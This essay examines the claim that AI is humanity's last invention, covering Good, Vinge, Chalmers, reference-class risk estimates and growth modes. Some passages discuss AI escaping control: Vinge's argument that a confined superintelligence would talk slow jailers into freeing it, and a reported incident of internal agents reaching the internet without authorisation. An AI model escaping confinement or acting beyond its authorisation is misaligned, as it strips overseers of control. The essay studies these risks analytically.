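# Will AI be the last world-changing technology, and what would that mean for existential risk?

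## What it means to call AI the last invention

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do work that otherwise requires human thought. Since the 1960s, some researchers have argued that a machine cleverer than any human would be the last invention humanity needs to make. Others see AI as the newest general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Firms use such technologies across the economy, and the technologies keep improving and lead to further inventions. People who hold this view expect more general-purpose technologies to follow AI. A third group expects AI to be the last invention because it will destroy humanity.

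The dispute matters for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one. If AI is the last technology that changes the world, humanity's prospects may depend on how one transition goes, whereas if it is one of a series, other dangers will follow, and perhaps other chances to repair what went wrong. But people who call AI "the last invention" mean at least four different things by "last", and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

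### Good's argument

The phrase goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a paragraph for the argument, in a paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and neural networks. It runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
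2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", on one condition: it must be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it.

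Most writers now say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligence", and mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Good's definition was stricter, since it covered all intellectual tasks. In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, with each improvement coming faster than the last.

The conclusion hardly depends on step 3, the explosion, although that step gets most of the attention. If a machine surpasses every human in all intellectual activities, including inventing, then it is the better inventor from the start. The explosion widens its lead and quickens the pace. But the conclusion does depend on how much inventing machines can do, which Good's paragraph does not address. He compares the machine with humans one at a time, whereas human invention is the work of millions of people. A single machine cleverer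 than Newton but as expensive to run as a national laboratory would leave human engineers plenty to do, and Good expected the first one to be very expensive. More than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, address the question of quantity in a recent paper. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they argue that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

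The word "need" makes Good's conclusion weaker than the slogan. He predicts that people will no longer need to invent, but they could still do so, just as people still sail though nobody needs a sail to cross an ocean. He also expects invention itself to continue. His introduction assumes that more machines will follow the first, that ultraintelligent machines will design all of them, and that he cannot guess the principles they will use.

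Good's condition is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, so they don't have to know how already. His claim about what people "need" to invent depends on this condition. If the machine is not docile, people still need at least one more invention, a means of controlling it, and they should have it before they turn the machine on. Quoting the sentence without the condition therefore omits a safety warning and also makes the claim stronger than Good's premises support.

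Good's claim is nonetheless usually repeated without its condition. James Barrat, in a book extract on Gizmodo, says that people who cite the paragraph almost always leave out two of Good's ideas. One is the paper's first sentence, which says that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) restates the conclusion without the condition, even though the article is about existential risk. Some writers do include it, such as the Marxist economist Roberts (2026), who quotes the whole sentence in a blog post, *AI*. Good himself is partly to blame, because he omits the condition when he repeats the claim at the end of his paper and adds that such a machine will more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

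Good was unsure, though, whether the machine would benefit humanity. Another writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds, and Good thought the machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might enable the human race to survive indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant. His earlier paper *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) is blunter. In it, people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and whether utopia or extermination follows depends on how the machines handle the matter. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

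### Vinge and Chalmers

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes Good's claim with its condition, then rejects the condition. He argues that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees, and he gives two reasons why control would fail. The first is that the machine would escape confinement. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, over some years of your own time you would surely hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He thinks a confined machine would do the same. The second is that any built-in rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour machines without them.

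Vinge's first argument assumes a machine that would try to escape, which a "docile" machine, in Good's word, would not do. The argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone could confine an unwilling machine, but it leaves open whether people could build a willing one. His second argument is broader, since it would apply to any safeguard that reduces performance.

Vinge also shifted the emphasis to speed. Once something more intelligent than humans drives progress, he argued, developments that people had expected to take a million years, if they expected them at all, would probably come within a century. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good's date has passed, and Vinge's range has not yet ended. The argument doesn't depend on either date, so a missed date is evidence against the forecaster's timing but not against the reasoning.

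In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into premises that can be checked one by one. He distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++, or superintelligence (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (within decades), and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (also within decades). Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of inclination, or people actively preventing the next step.

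Chalmers also fills a gap in Good's second step by explaining why a machine that designs better than humans could design something better than itself. Such a machine can design a better machine than the best that humans can design, and it is itself a machine that humans designed. The same reasoning applies to each successor. This shows that each machine can be better than the last, but not by how much. For that he needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that a machine's skill at designing intelligent machines always rises in proportion to its own intelligence. The thesis could be false. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to about 21% in total, however many generations follow, which is far from an explosion. Models and data are needed to determine whether the real feedback loop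 would grow or die out.

Chalmers quotes Good's sentence only up to "need ever make" and leaves out the rest. In his case the omission does little harm, because he concludes only that superintelligence will exist, and he lists the end of the human race among the dangers. He also argues that an explosion in one ability increases another only to the extent that the two are correlated, which people who call AI the last invention tend to overlook. A machine's skill at designing machines might rise without limit while its skill at some other kind of invention rose slowly.

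Refuting the feedback loop, however, would not rule out superintelligence. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, describes four routes to superintelligence from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). They are self-improvement, larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among many AI agents.

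### Four readings of "last"

In the reading closest to Good's, last by handover, AI is the last invention humans need to make because machines do the inventing afterwards. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) pictured machines taking on the most difficult problems of science while human scientists "take a back seat". The claim would be false if people working with machines still invented important things that machines alone could not, long after machines had overtaken the best humans on every test of intellect anyone could devise. Good allowed that this might happen if machine intelligence has a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there is none. An editor of the volume added that it might also happen if human scientists get clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language. The editor's main example, psychical research, is less convincing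 today, but the same worry applies to any craft that people learn by handling things. The difference between "nearly every intellectual task" and "all" therefore matters, because humans would still be needed if inventing depended on one skill that machines lacked.

Handover can also be partial. Stan reports figures from the same paper showing that the share of research and development work AI did under only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Handover can also happen in one field before others. Researchers in China, whose work features in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, write of "the last AI built by humans", a system that creates its own successors. Such a system could exist while people still have to design vaccines and bridges.

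Last by completion is a much bolder claim. It means that soon after AI, every major technology that is possible will have been invented. The claim would be false if major inventions kept arriving for generations. It would be harder to confirm, because invention could stop for other reasons. Vinge describes a case without superintelligence, in which computer hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work. People would probably look back on a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress". Much would still be left to invent. Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion might push speed and intelligence to the limits of what is physically possible. That would be completion for thinking machines, but it does not settle how many other technologies physics allows, or how soon anyone could reach the state in which none remain to be invented, which some writers call technological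 maturity.

In the third reading, last by lock-in, inventions continue after AI but no longer change who decides how the world is run. Good came close to this reading in 1962, when he wrote that there should eventually be only one of his "oracles", under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. Lock-in adds that such an arrangement would last. A later invention would refute this claim if it let another group take control from whoever held it after AI, as firearms once undid the advantage of castles and armoured horsemen. No period of stability, however long, would prove it. The claim also assumes that intelligence brings power, which Good's argument does not. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) distinguishes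 the two, arguing that if power is the capacity to act in the real world, a machine might be extremely intelligent and have none.

On the last reading, AI is the final invention because it destroys humanity or ends humanity's control over its own future, so humans invent nothing more that matters. Vinge names physical extinction as one possibility and suspects that it may not be the scariest. In their paper, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors put the marginalisation or extinction of humanity at the extreme end of what a loss of control could lead to. The claim would be shown false for practical purposes if humans lived alongside superintelligent machines for a long period and still made the important decisions. Human survival so far is much weaker evidence against the claim, which concerns machines more capable than any that people have lived with.

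### How the readings relate

Somebody who accepts handover should expect more world-changing technology after AI, and sooner, which if anything counts against completion. Good expected medicine, with machines at work on it, to make "giant strides every month", and by "explosive" development he meant development far faster than any science had ever seen. Rough Type's *The last invention*, a sceptical blog post, sums up his forecast as "innumerable new inventions". The heads of AI companies make similar predictions. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects AI to lead to nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. To get from handover to completion, one has to add that the stock of possible technologies is limited and that a fast enough inventor could exhaust it soon.

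Handing over the inventing is also different from handing over the decisions. A government might commission every invention from machines and still fall because of one of those inventions. Lock-in could happen without any handover, if a regime used quite ordinary AI to watch its citizens and entrenched itself for good while human scientists carried on much as before.

Destruction does not require handover either. An AI could cause extinction if it were good enough at one dangerous thing, such as helping someone design a pathogen, even if it were a mediocre inventor in every other field. Destruction also does not imply completion, because machines that had displaced humanity might go on inventing for a very long time. Destruction overlaps with lock-in if humans permanently lose control to machines.

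Calling AI the largest technological change so far is also different from calling it the last, though people often offer evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second. Vinge's comparison of the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth is about size. The largest technology to date can have a larger successor, as every previous record-holder did, and the last technology need not be large. If an asteroid killed everyone next year, the last invention might be a minor product patented the week before. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three components: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. None of these components implies that the discontinuity will be the final one.

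### The counting problem

Suppose that in 2045 an AI designs a cheap fusion reactor, and within twenty years energy costs almost nothing. Is the reactor a new world-changing technology, or an effect of AI?

Whether AI is the last world-changing technology depends on how one counts the technologies that AI designs. If every technology that changes society enough counts separately, whoever or whatever designed it, then a world-changing reactor designed by AI would mean that AI was not the last. If whatever AI designs counts as part of AI, then AI is still the last. Two people can therefore agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether AI is last.

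Once machines do all the inventing, counting by origin credits every later invention to AI by definition, so nothing that happened could show that AI was not last. The rule also works badly for the past. Radio and the computer grew out of electricity, and AI runs on computers, so AI would count as an effect of electricity and not as a separate entry on the list. Electricity in turn owes a good deal to steam engines and metalworking, and tracing origins back far enough would make fire, or perhaps language, the last world-changing technology.

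One argument for counting by origin is that electricity only made radio possible and people designed it, whereas AI would do the designing itself. That difference is real, but it is the same one that handover describes. If we count by origin for this reason, calling AI the last world-changing technology means only that machines will do the inventing from now on. Counting by effect seems better for comparisons with steam or electricity, because it treats AI like its predecessors and allows the claim to be proved wrong.

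Some cases will still be borderline. In Good's 1962 essay, the main machines design cheap robots whose "brains" would probably sit inside the main machines and send instructions to the bodies. These robots could be classed as either robotics or AI. Good saw a similar difficulty in counting the machines themselves, and said that if they communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several.

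The choice affects risk estimates. One analyst might count the risk that an AI-designed pathogen kills most of humanity under AI, while another counts it under biotechnology. Adding their estimates together may then count the same catastrophe twice, or omit it if each analyst assumed the other had included it.

### From "last" to existential risk

The claim that AI will be the last invention can mean that AI will destroy humanity. In that sense, arguing that AI is an existential risk because it will be the last invention is valid but circular, since the premise already asserts the catastrophe and needs evidence of its own.

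On the other readings, the argument is no longer circular, but it is still invalid as stated. Handover on Good's condition is the future he hoped for, with docile machines doing the work. Completion is compatible with a long and prosperous human future in which nothing big is left to invent. Lock-in would be an existential catastrophe if it fixed a terrible order, but might be the opposite if it fixed a good one. In practice, people usually go wrong by switching between meanings. A reader finds Good's case for handover persuasive, agrees that AI is "the last invention", and a page later takes the same words as a prediction of doom.

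If machines take over invention and meet Good's condition of being docile, the result is roughly his utopia, but if they are not docile, destruction becomes a real possibility. So the relevant evidence is whether AI systems stay within the limits people set. Stan mentions a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation, and OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models. A single incident is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it bears directly on docility, whether or not AI turns out to be last in any of the other senses.

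## Choosing the past technologies to compare AI with

To estimate how likely a new driver is to crash, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. Every driver belongs to many such classes with different crash rates, such as teenagers, villagers and owners of sports cars, but the insurer has millions of records and can find out which class predicts best. For AI there are at most a few dozen past cases, and there is no other AI transition on which to test the possible classes. People who compare AI with electricity or the atomic bomb have picked a reference class, often without arguing for it, and that choice determines much of what they conclude.

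### The candidates

Economists usually compare AI with general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) named the class in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, giving as examples the steam engine, the electric motor and, more tentatively, semiconductors and computers. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, lists 24 such technologies in history, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, including writing, bronze, printing, railways and even the factory system.

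The count of 24 is open to dispute. The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, defend their list in a later review, *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*. They say that some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, and that the difference between these and other technologies is "a matter of degree". One of their six criteria is that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tip pen. Lasers qualify, although they fitted into the existing economy and so caused little upheaval. The economic historian Joel Mokyr was not wholly convinced, and in his review of *Economic Transformations* (Mokyr 2006) he asks why ships are on the list when the screw and the pulley are not.

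Bekar and his co-authors chose a long list of general-purpose technologies partly to study how they interact and replace one another. That is a good reason for modelling growth, but it has nothing to do with danger. The list includes no weapon that could destroy civilisation. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) reports that few scholars class nuclear weapons or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies. So general-purpose technologies have a clean safety record partly because the class consists of technologies such as wheels, ships and printing presses.

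A second option is to compare AI with economy-wide revolutions. Everyone includes the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and many people add a digital one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also divide the period since 1770 more finely, into five technological transformations, from the large-scale use of coal to the merging of computers with telecommunications.

Others compare AI with nuclear weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that AI's developers had declared it a threat on a par with nuclear war (quoted in Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that mistakes with either technology could be global and irreversible, but says the two spread differently. A bomb needs rare materials and a large industrial plant, whereas anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its weights, the numbers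 that make up the trained system, are public. The comparison may therefore make AI look easier to contain than it is. It may also make AI look worse than it is, because AI has many peaceful uses and a bomb has hardly any.

The last candidate is the rise of a dominant species, the idea behind Vinge's remark about rabbits and chimpanzees. *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, and the Neanderthals and other human species disappeared, though researchers still dispute how much our ancestors caused this. This is the only candidate in which the newcomer was more capable than those already there, which is what worries people most about superintelligence. But AI differs from *Homo sapiens* in that its developers design it to be useful to people and can test it before release.

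### Levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mainly wanted to sort out what people mean when they call AI "transformative". They propose three levels, all of which require change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it, whatever its will, knowledge and resources. Getting rid of electricity now, for instance, would probably kill a great many people.

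- Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain irreversibly, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI must also be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
- Radically transformative AI must be extreme as well as broad. It would have to shift the measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, or reverse trends that people had thought irreversible.

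Most other writers reserve "transformative AI" for the top level, AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

AI is hard to compare with past technologies at the top level, because no single technology seems to have reached that level alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that one has, and think that clusters of technologies produced the radical changes, perhaps together with other social causes. They say that one critical technology seems to have started each revolution, domesticated plants in the agricultural and steam power in the industrial. But *Economic Transformations*, as Mokyr summarises it, treats steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution. If AI is one technology, then, it would have to do something unprecedented to reach the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone respond that AI is arguably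 a method that gives rise to a whole cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robot learning. That may well be right, but it makes AI's place in history depend on how one counts technologies, as does whether AI is the "last" one.

The levels also measure how much change a technology causes rather than how dangerous it is. Nuclear weapons are on the lowest level, below electricity, even though they could destroy civilisation. (Nate Silver's technological Richter scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change society, has the same limitation.) The levels don't have to arrive in order, either. Nuclear weapons did not lead to anything broader, at least not directly, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could bring radical change without a smaller transformation first to serve as a warning.

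### What the numbers come to

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of class. The rule assumes that every technology in a class has the same unknown probability *p* of causing an existential catastrophe, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely before we look at any cases. If *n* cases then pass without a catastrophe, we weight each value of *p* by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which makes high values less likely. The weighted average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2), and this is the estimated chance of catastrophe in the next case.

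| Past cases | *n* | Chance that the next case is a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 4% |
| Technological transformations since 1770 | 5 | 14% |
| Agricultural, industrial and digital revolutions | 3 | 20% |
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions only | 2 | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 33% |
| Nothing comparable | 0 | 50% |

Every row uses the same fact, that no technology has caused an existential catastrophe so far. The estimates differ only because the classes do. Leaving the computer out of a class that includes farming and industry raises the estimated risk from AI by five percentage points, without any new information about AI. The dominant-species comparison gives a higher estimate still. If we count the arrival of humans from the Neanderthals' side, there is one case and one catastrophe, and the general form of the rule, (*s* + 1)/(*n* +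 2) for *s* catastrophes in *n* cases, gives 67%.

I don't think anyone should believe these percentages, including the reassuring 4%. The starting assumption is hard to defend for most of the list, because it implies that humanity had only a 1 in 25 chance of surviving all 24 general-purpose technologies, and technologies such as bronze were surely not that dangerous. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of the initial weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1. It lowers the estimates to 2% for the 24 technologies, 12.5% for three revolutions and 25% for nuclear weapons alone, but they remain as far apart as before.

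The result also depends on what counts as a case. Nuclear weapons are one case if we count technologies, but 81 if we count the years since 1945. With years as cases, the rule gives about a 1.2% chance of catastrophe in the next year and about a 50% chance over the next 81 years. The table enters nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology as safe, although all three could still cause a catastrophe.

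Averaging the classes still requires a judgement about how much weight to give each one. An analyst who gives 50% to general-purpose technologies, 30% to the three revolutions and 20% to nuclear weapons gets about 15%. Swapping the weights for general-purpose technologies and nuclear weapons gives about 23%. Stating the weights at least lets other people see the judgement.

It seems better to start from how the harm would happen and then look for past cases that share that feature. If the worry is that AI will help someone make a pathogen, the history of weapons and how they spread is relevant, and the history of railways mostly isn't. If the worry is that machines will displace humans, we can't learn much from any of the 24 technologies, because none of them could pursue a goal. They are also a poor guide to whether AI will be the last world-changing technology. None of them was the last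 major invention, so the rule gives a 4% chance that the next one will be, but none of them could invent anything, and the handover claim depends entirely on AI being able to.

### What survivors can observe

If one of those technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be here to draw up the table. Survivors will always see a history without extinction, whether the danger was slight or they were extremely lucky. A co-author of the paper *Probing the improbable* made this point in a comment on the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, saying that even if planets often blew up, the only observers left would be the lucky few, who would think they had evidence of safety.

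The comment mentions a partial remedy based on timing, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2005. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would appear early in the history of the universe, before a disaster destroyed their planet. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare. It is hard to see how to apply this method to inventions, since we know of only one species that makes them.

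This selection effect hides extinction, but not every existential catastrophe. People living under a permanent worldwide tyranny could notice it, as could the survivors of a technology that killed a third of humanity. So the absence of such events from the historical record is real evidence, though it comes from few cases.

Smaller disasters can drop out of view in a similar way. Makrehchi lists seven past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that history has no true singularities, only rapid changes that remained governable. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the continents after 1492. Makrehchi says states and markets absorbed it. European states did, but many of the peoples of the Americas lost most of their population and control of their land, which looks much more like a singularity than a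 change that remained governable.

### The record of failed predictions

A popular argument instead compares warnings about AI with earlier warnings that proved wrong. It holds that because people were wrong to worry about overpopulation, global cooling and even coffee, people who worry about AI are wrong too. In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the coffee version a "coffeepocalypse" and tries to find a form of the argument that works. As stated, the argument fails because one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everyone already knew. He compares it to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

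A better version of the argument would use frequency. We would collect all the predictions that something new would bring disaster, without cherry-picking, and calculate what share came true. If the share is one in a hundred, we should start by giving the next such prediction about a 1% chance of being right, and whoever makes it should offer specific evidence for a higher number. This reasoning is sound, and it is how the insurer estimates risk.

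But nobody seems to have made the collection. A fair one would also have to include dangers that people worried about too little. Alexander's examples are tobacco, lead in petrol, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before the First World War. He suspects that a proper count may be impossible even in principle. It would need a way to score warnings that didn't come true because people heeded them, such as the warning that certain refrigerants would destroy the ozone layer. It would also have to check whether the warnings that supposedly failed were really wrong. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in coffee houses before both the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

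People who think AI is dangerous sometimes argue in the same way, and Alexander admits he liked one example. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the possibility of nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. The story is a warning against confident claims that superintelligence is impossible. But experts have also said, correctly, that perpetual motion is impossible.

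A defender of the argument could reply that tobacco and lead killed many people without threatening the species, and that predictions of the actual end of the world have failed every time. This is a fair answer to Alexander's counterexamples. But anyone alive to check will always find that such predictions have failed, because one that came true would leave nobody to record it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) mentions a similar argument, that a catastrophe on this scale has not happened yet, and replies that the past is an unreliable basis for predicting AI. The survey is hardly neutral, since it sorts sceptical views by the kind of mistake each one supposedly makes. If its reply is right, history is also a poor guide to AI's danger, and the comparison with the Neanderthals has to be dropped too.

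### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists once checked a claim about the end of the world directly, without asking how earlier claims like it had turned out. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, some wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. At very high temperatures, light atomic nuclei collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If a bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and this heated the surrounding air enough to fuse its nitrogen too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the physicist Arthur Compton worried about this at one point.

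Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a report of August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons radiate energy away. Since air is transparent, most of that radiation escapes. If the losses are greater than the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately assumed that they react much more readily than anyone believed. The losses were still greater. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could produce them, and at those temperatures a further effect would drain energy from the reaction.

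Even so, the report ends by citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and calling for more work. It isn't clear how closely it follows the reasoning that the physicists relied on before the test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that they already knew ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it, according to Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that, while there was not the remotest possibility of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, the risk had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

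Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled the question in 1979, when they worked out what such a reaction would need to spread. They found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, and the water would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has.

For AI, the intelligence explosion comes closest to having a similar structure. It too depends on whether gains outpace losses, and in Chalmers's example, where each improvement yields only half as much in the next generation, the reaction dies out. But the physicists had a definite mechanism, understood the laws governing the forces between nuclei very well, and could allow for what they didn't know by assuming the worst. Nobody has a law for how much a given gain in intelligence helps in designing the next machine. People can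 measure the rate for present systems and extrapolate, but being in roughly that position made Teller less sure about the first test.

For loss of control, the nearest equivalent might be to assume that an AI system is hostile and then show that it still could not do serious harm. This follows the physicists' practice of exaggerating the danger, and it may work for weak systems. It gets harder as systems improve, and developers would have to repeat it for each new model, whereas the properties of nitrogen don't change. A hostile AI system could also look for flaws in the calculation and exploit them. And no calculation about a machine would cover what people choose to do with it. Teller thought this was already true of the hydrogen bomb, and told Fermi that its danger "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

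### Continuous, unprecedented or inevitable

Recent writers disagree about which past technologies AI resembles. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, presents AI as the latest of six waves of innovation and expects it to help bring about later ones, which would mean that it isn't the last. Those who call AI a "normal technology" also stress its continuity with earlier technologies. But the six waves describe only the past, and Zeytoon-Nejad says that AI differs from earlier automation because it replaces mental work. Whether the series continues as before depends on how much that difference matters. Leusin, Jindra and Hain (2021), in *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, doubted that AI fits the category of general-purpose technology at all, partly because people can build it into so many other technologies that its spread is hard to measure.

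Makrehchi thinks AI's typical effects follow the pattern of past technologies, but its worst effects may be unprecedented. He offers five tests for telling when AI breaks from that pattern. The tests are whether simple trends still predict AI performance, whether systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits and similar checks still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether schools, courts and labour markets can adapt within years. These tests are more useful than arguing over analogies because their results can change with new evidence. But Makrehchi gives no thresholds, and at least two of the tests, those for failing oversight and overwhelmed institutions, would detect a break only after it had begun.

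Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that the dispute is less technical than it appears. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They attribute much of the disagreement to different views of how history unfolds. Both sides have made bad forecasts from smooth curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. I would not go as far as Fisher and Severini, because we can test whether a machine can do a given piece of research. But such tests can't settle whether AI is more like the dynamo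 or the atomic bomb.

They are also right that belief in a particular history can affect what happens, whereas Compton's beliefs had no effect on the chance of the atmosphere catching fire. Some transformationalists think the change is inevitable. A company or government that believes this has a reason to bring it about first, which makes the change more likely and leaves less time for precautions.

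## Checking the record of economic growth for earlier breaks

Researchers can look for turning points in history by studying world output, the value of everything people produce in a year. This way, they don't have to decide first which inventions to count. If farming or steam power greatly changed what humanity could do, output should have started to grow faster.

Anything that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals, such as every 35 years at 2% a year, and forms a straight line on a chart where each step up means ten times as much. A break is a point where the line becomes steeper and stays that way. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, counts a break only if output doubles in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. For example, a doubling in 250 years counts only if output had never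 before doubled within 1,000 years. World output seems to have passed this test between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably also at some time between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution fails it because a slower doubling came first, so it counts as a break only if we allow breaks to be fairly gradual.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, each far faster than the one before. He fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

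| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

The surprisingly late date for industry follows from how Hanson joins the modes. If the old mode alone would produce *x* and the new one *y*, he takes total output to be the *a*-th root of *x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ. When *a* is large, the total is close to the larger of *x* and *y*, so the new mode takes over almost at once. The changeover is very slow when *a* is close to 0. The best fit for farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, perhaps because factories and farms helped each other. On this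 fit, the industrial changeover reached its midpoint only in 2020. The economy was heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, but when Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years.

He then assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by the speed-up from hunting to farming gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks. The speed-up from farming to industry gives 2.3 weeks, and the one from brains to hunting gives 2.1 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year.

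Hanson calls this estimate "remarkably precise", but the precision depends heavily on his choice of formula. He fitted the data almost as well by adding four exponentials together, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. That version splits industry into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years, and its estimates for the next mode range from under three weeks to four years. In another version of the abstract, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode in which the economy doubles in days.

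Growth since he wrote also counts against the 6.3-year figure. His formula implies that output should have been doubling about every 13 years around 2010. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, it took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Starting from 19 years, the same speed-ups imply a next mode in which output doubles every four to seven weeks. That is still extremely fast, so the starting point matters much less than whether two past speed-ups are any guide to a third.

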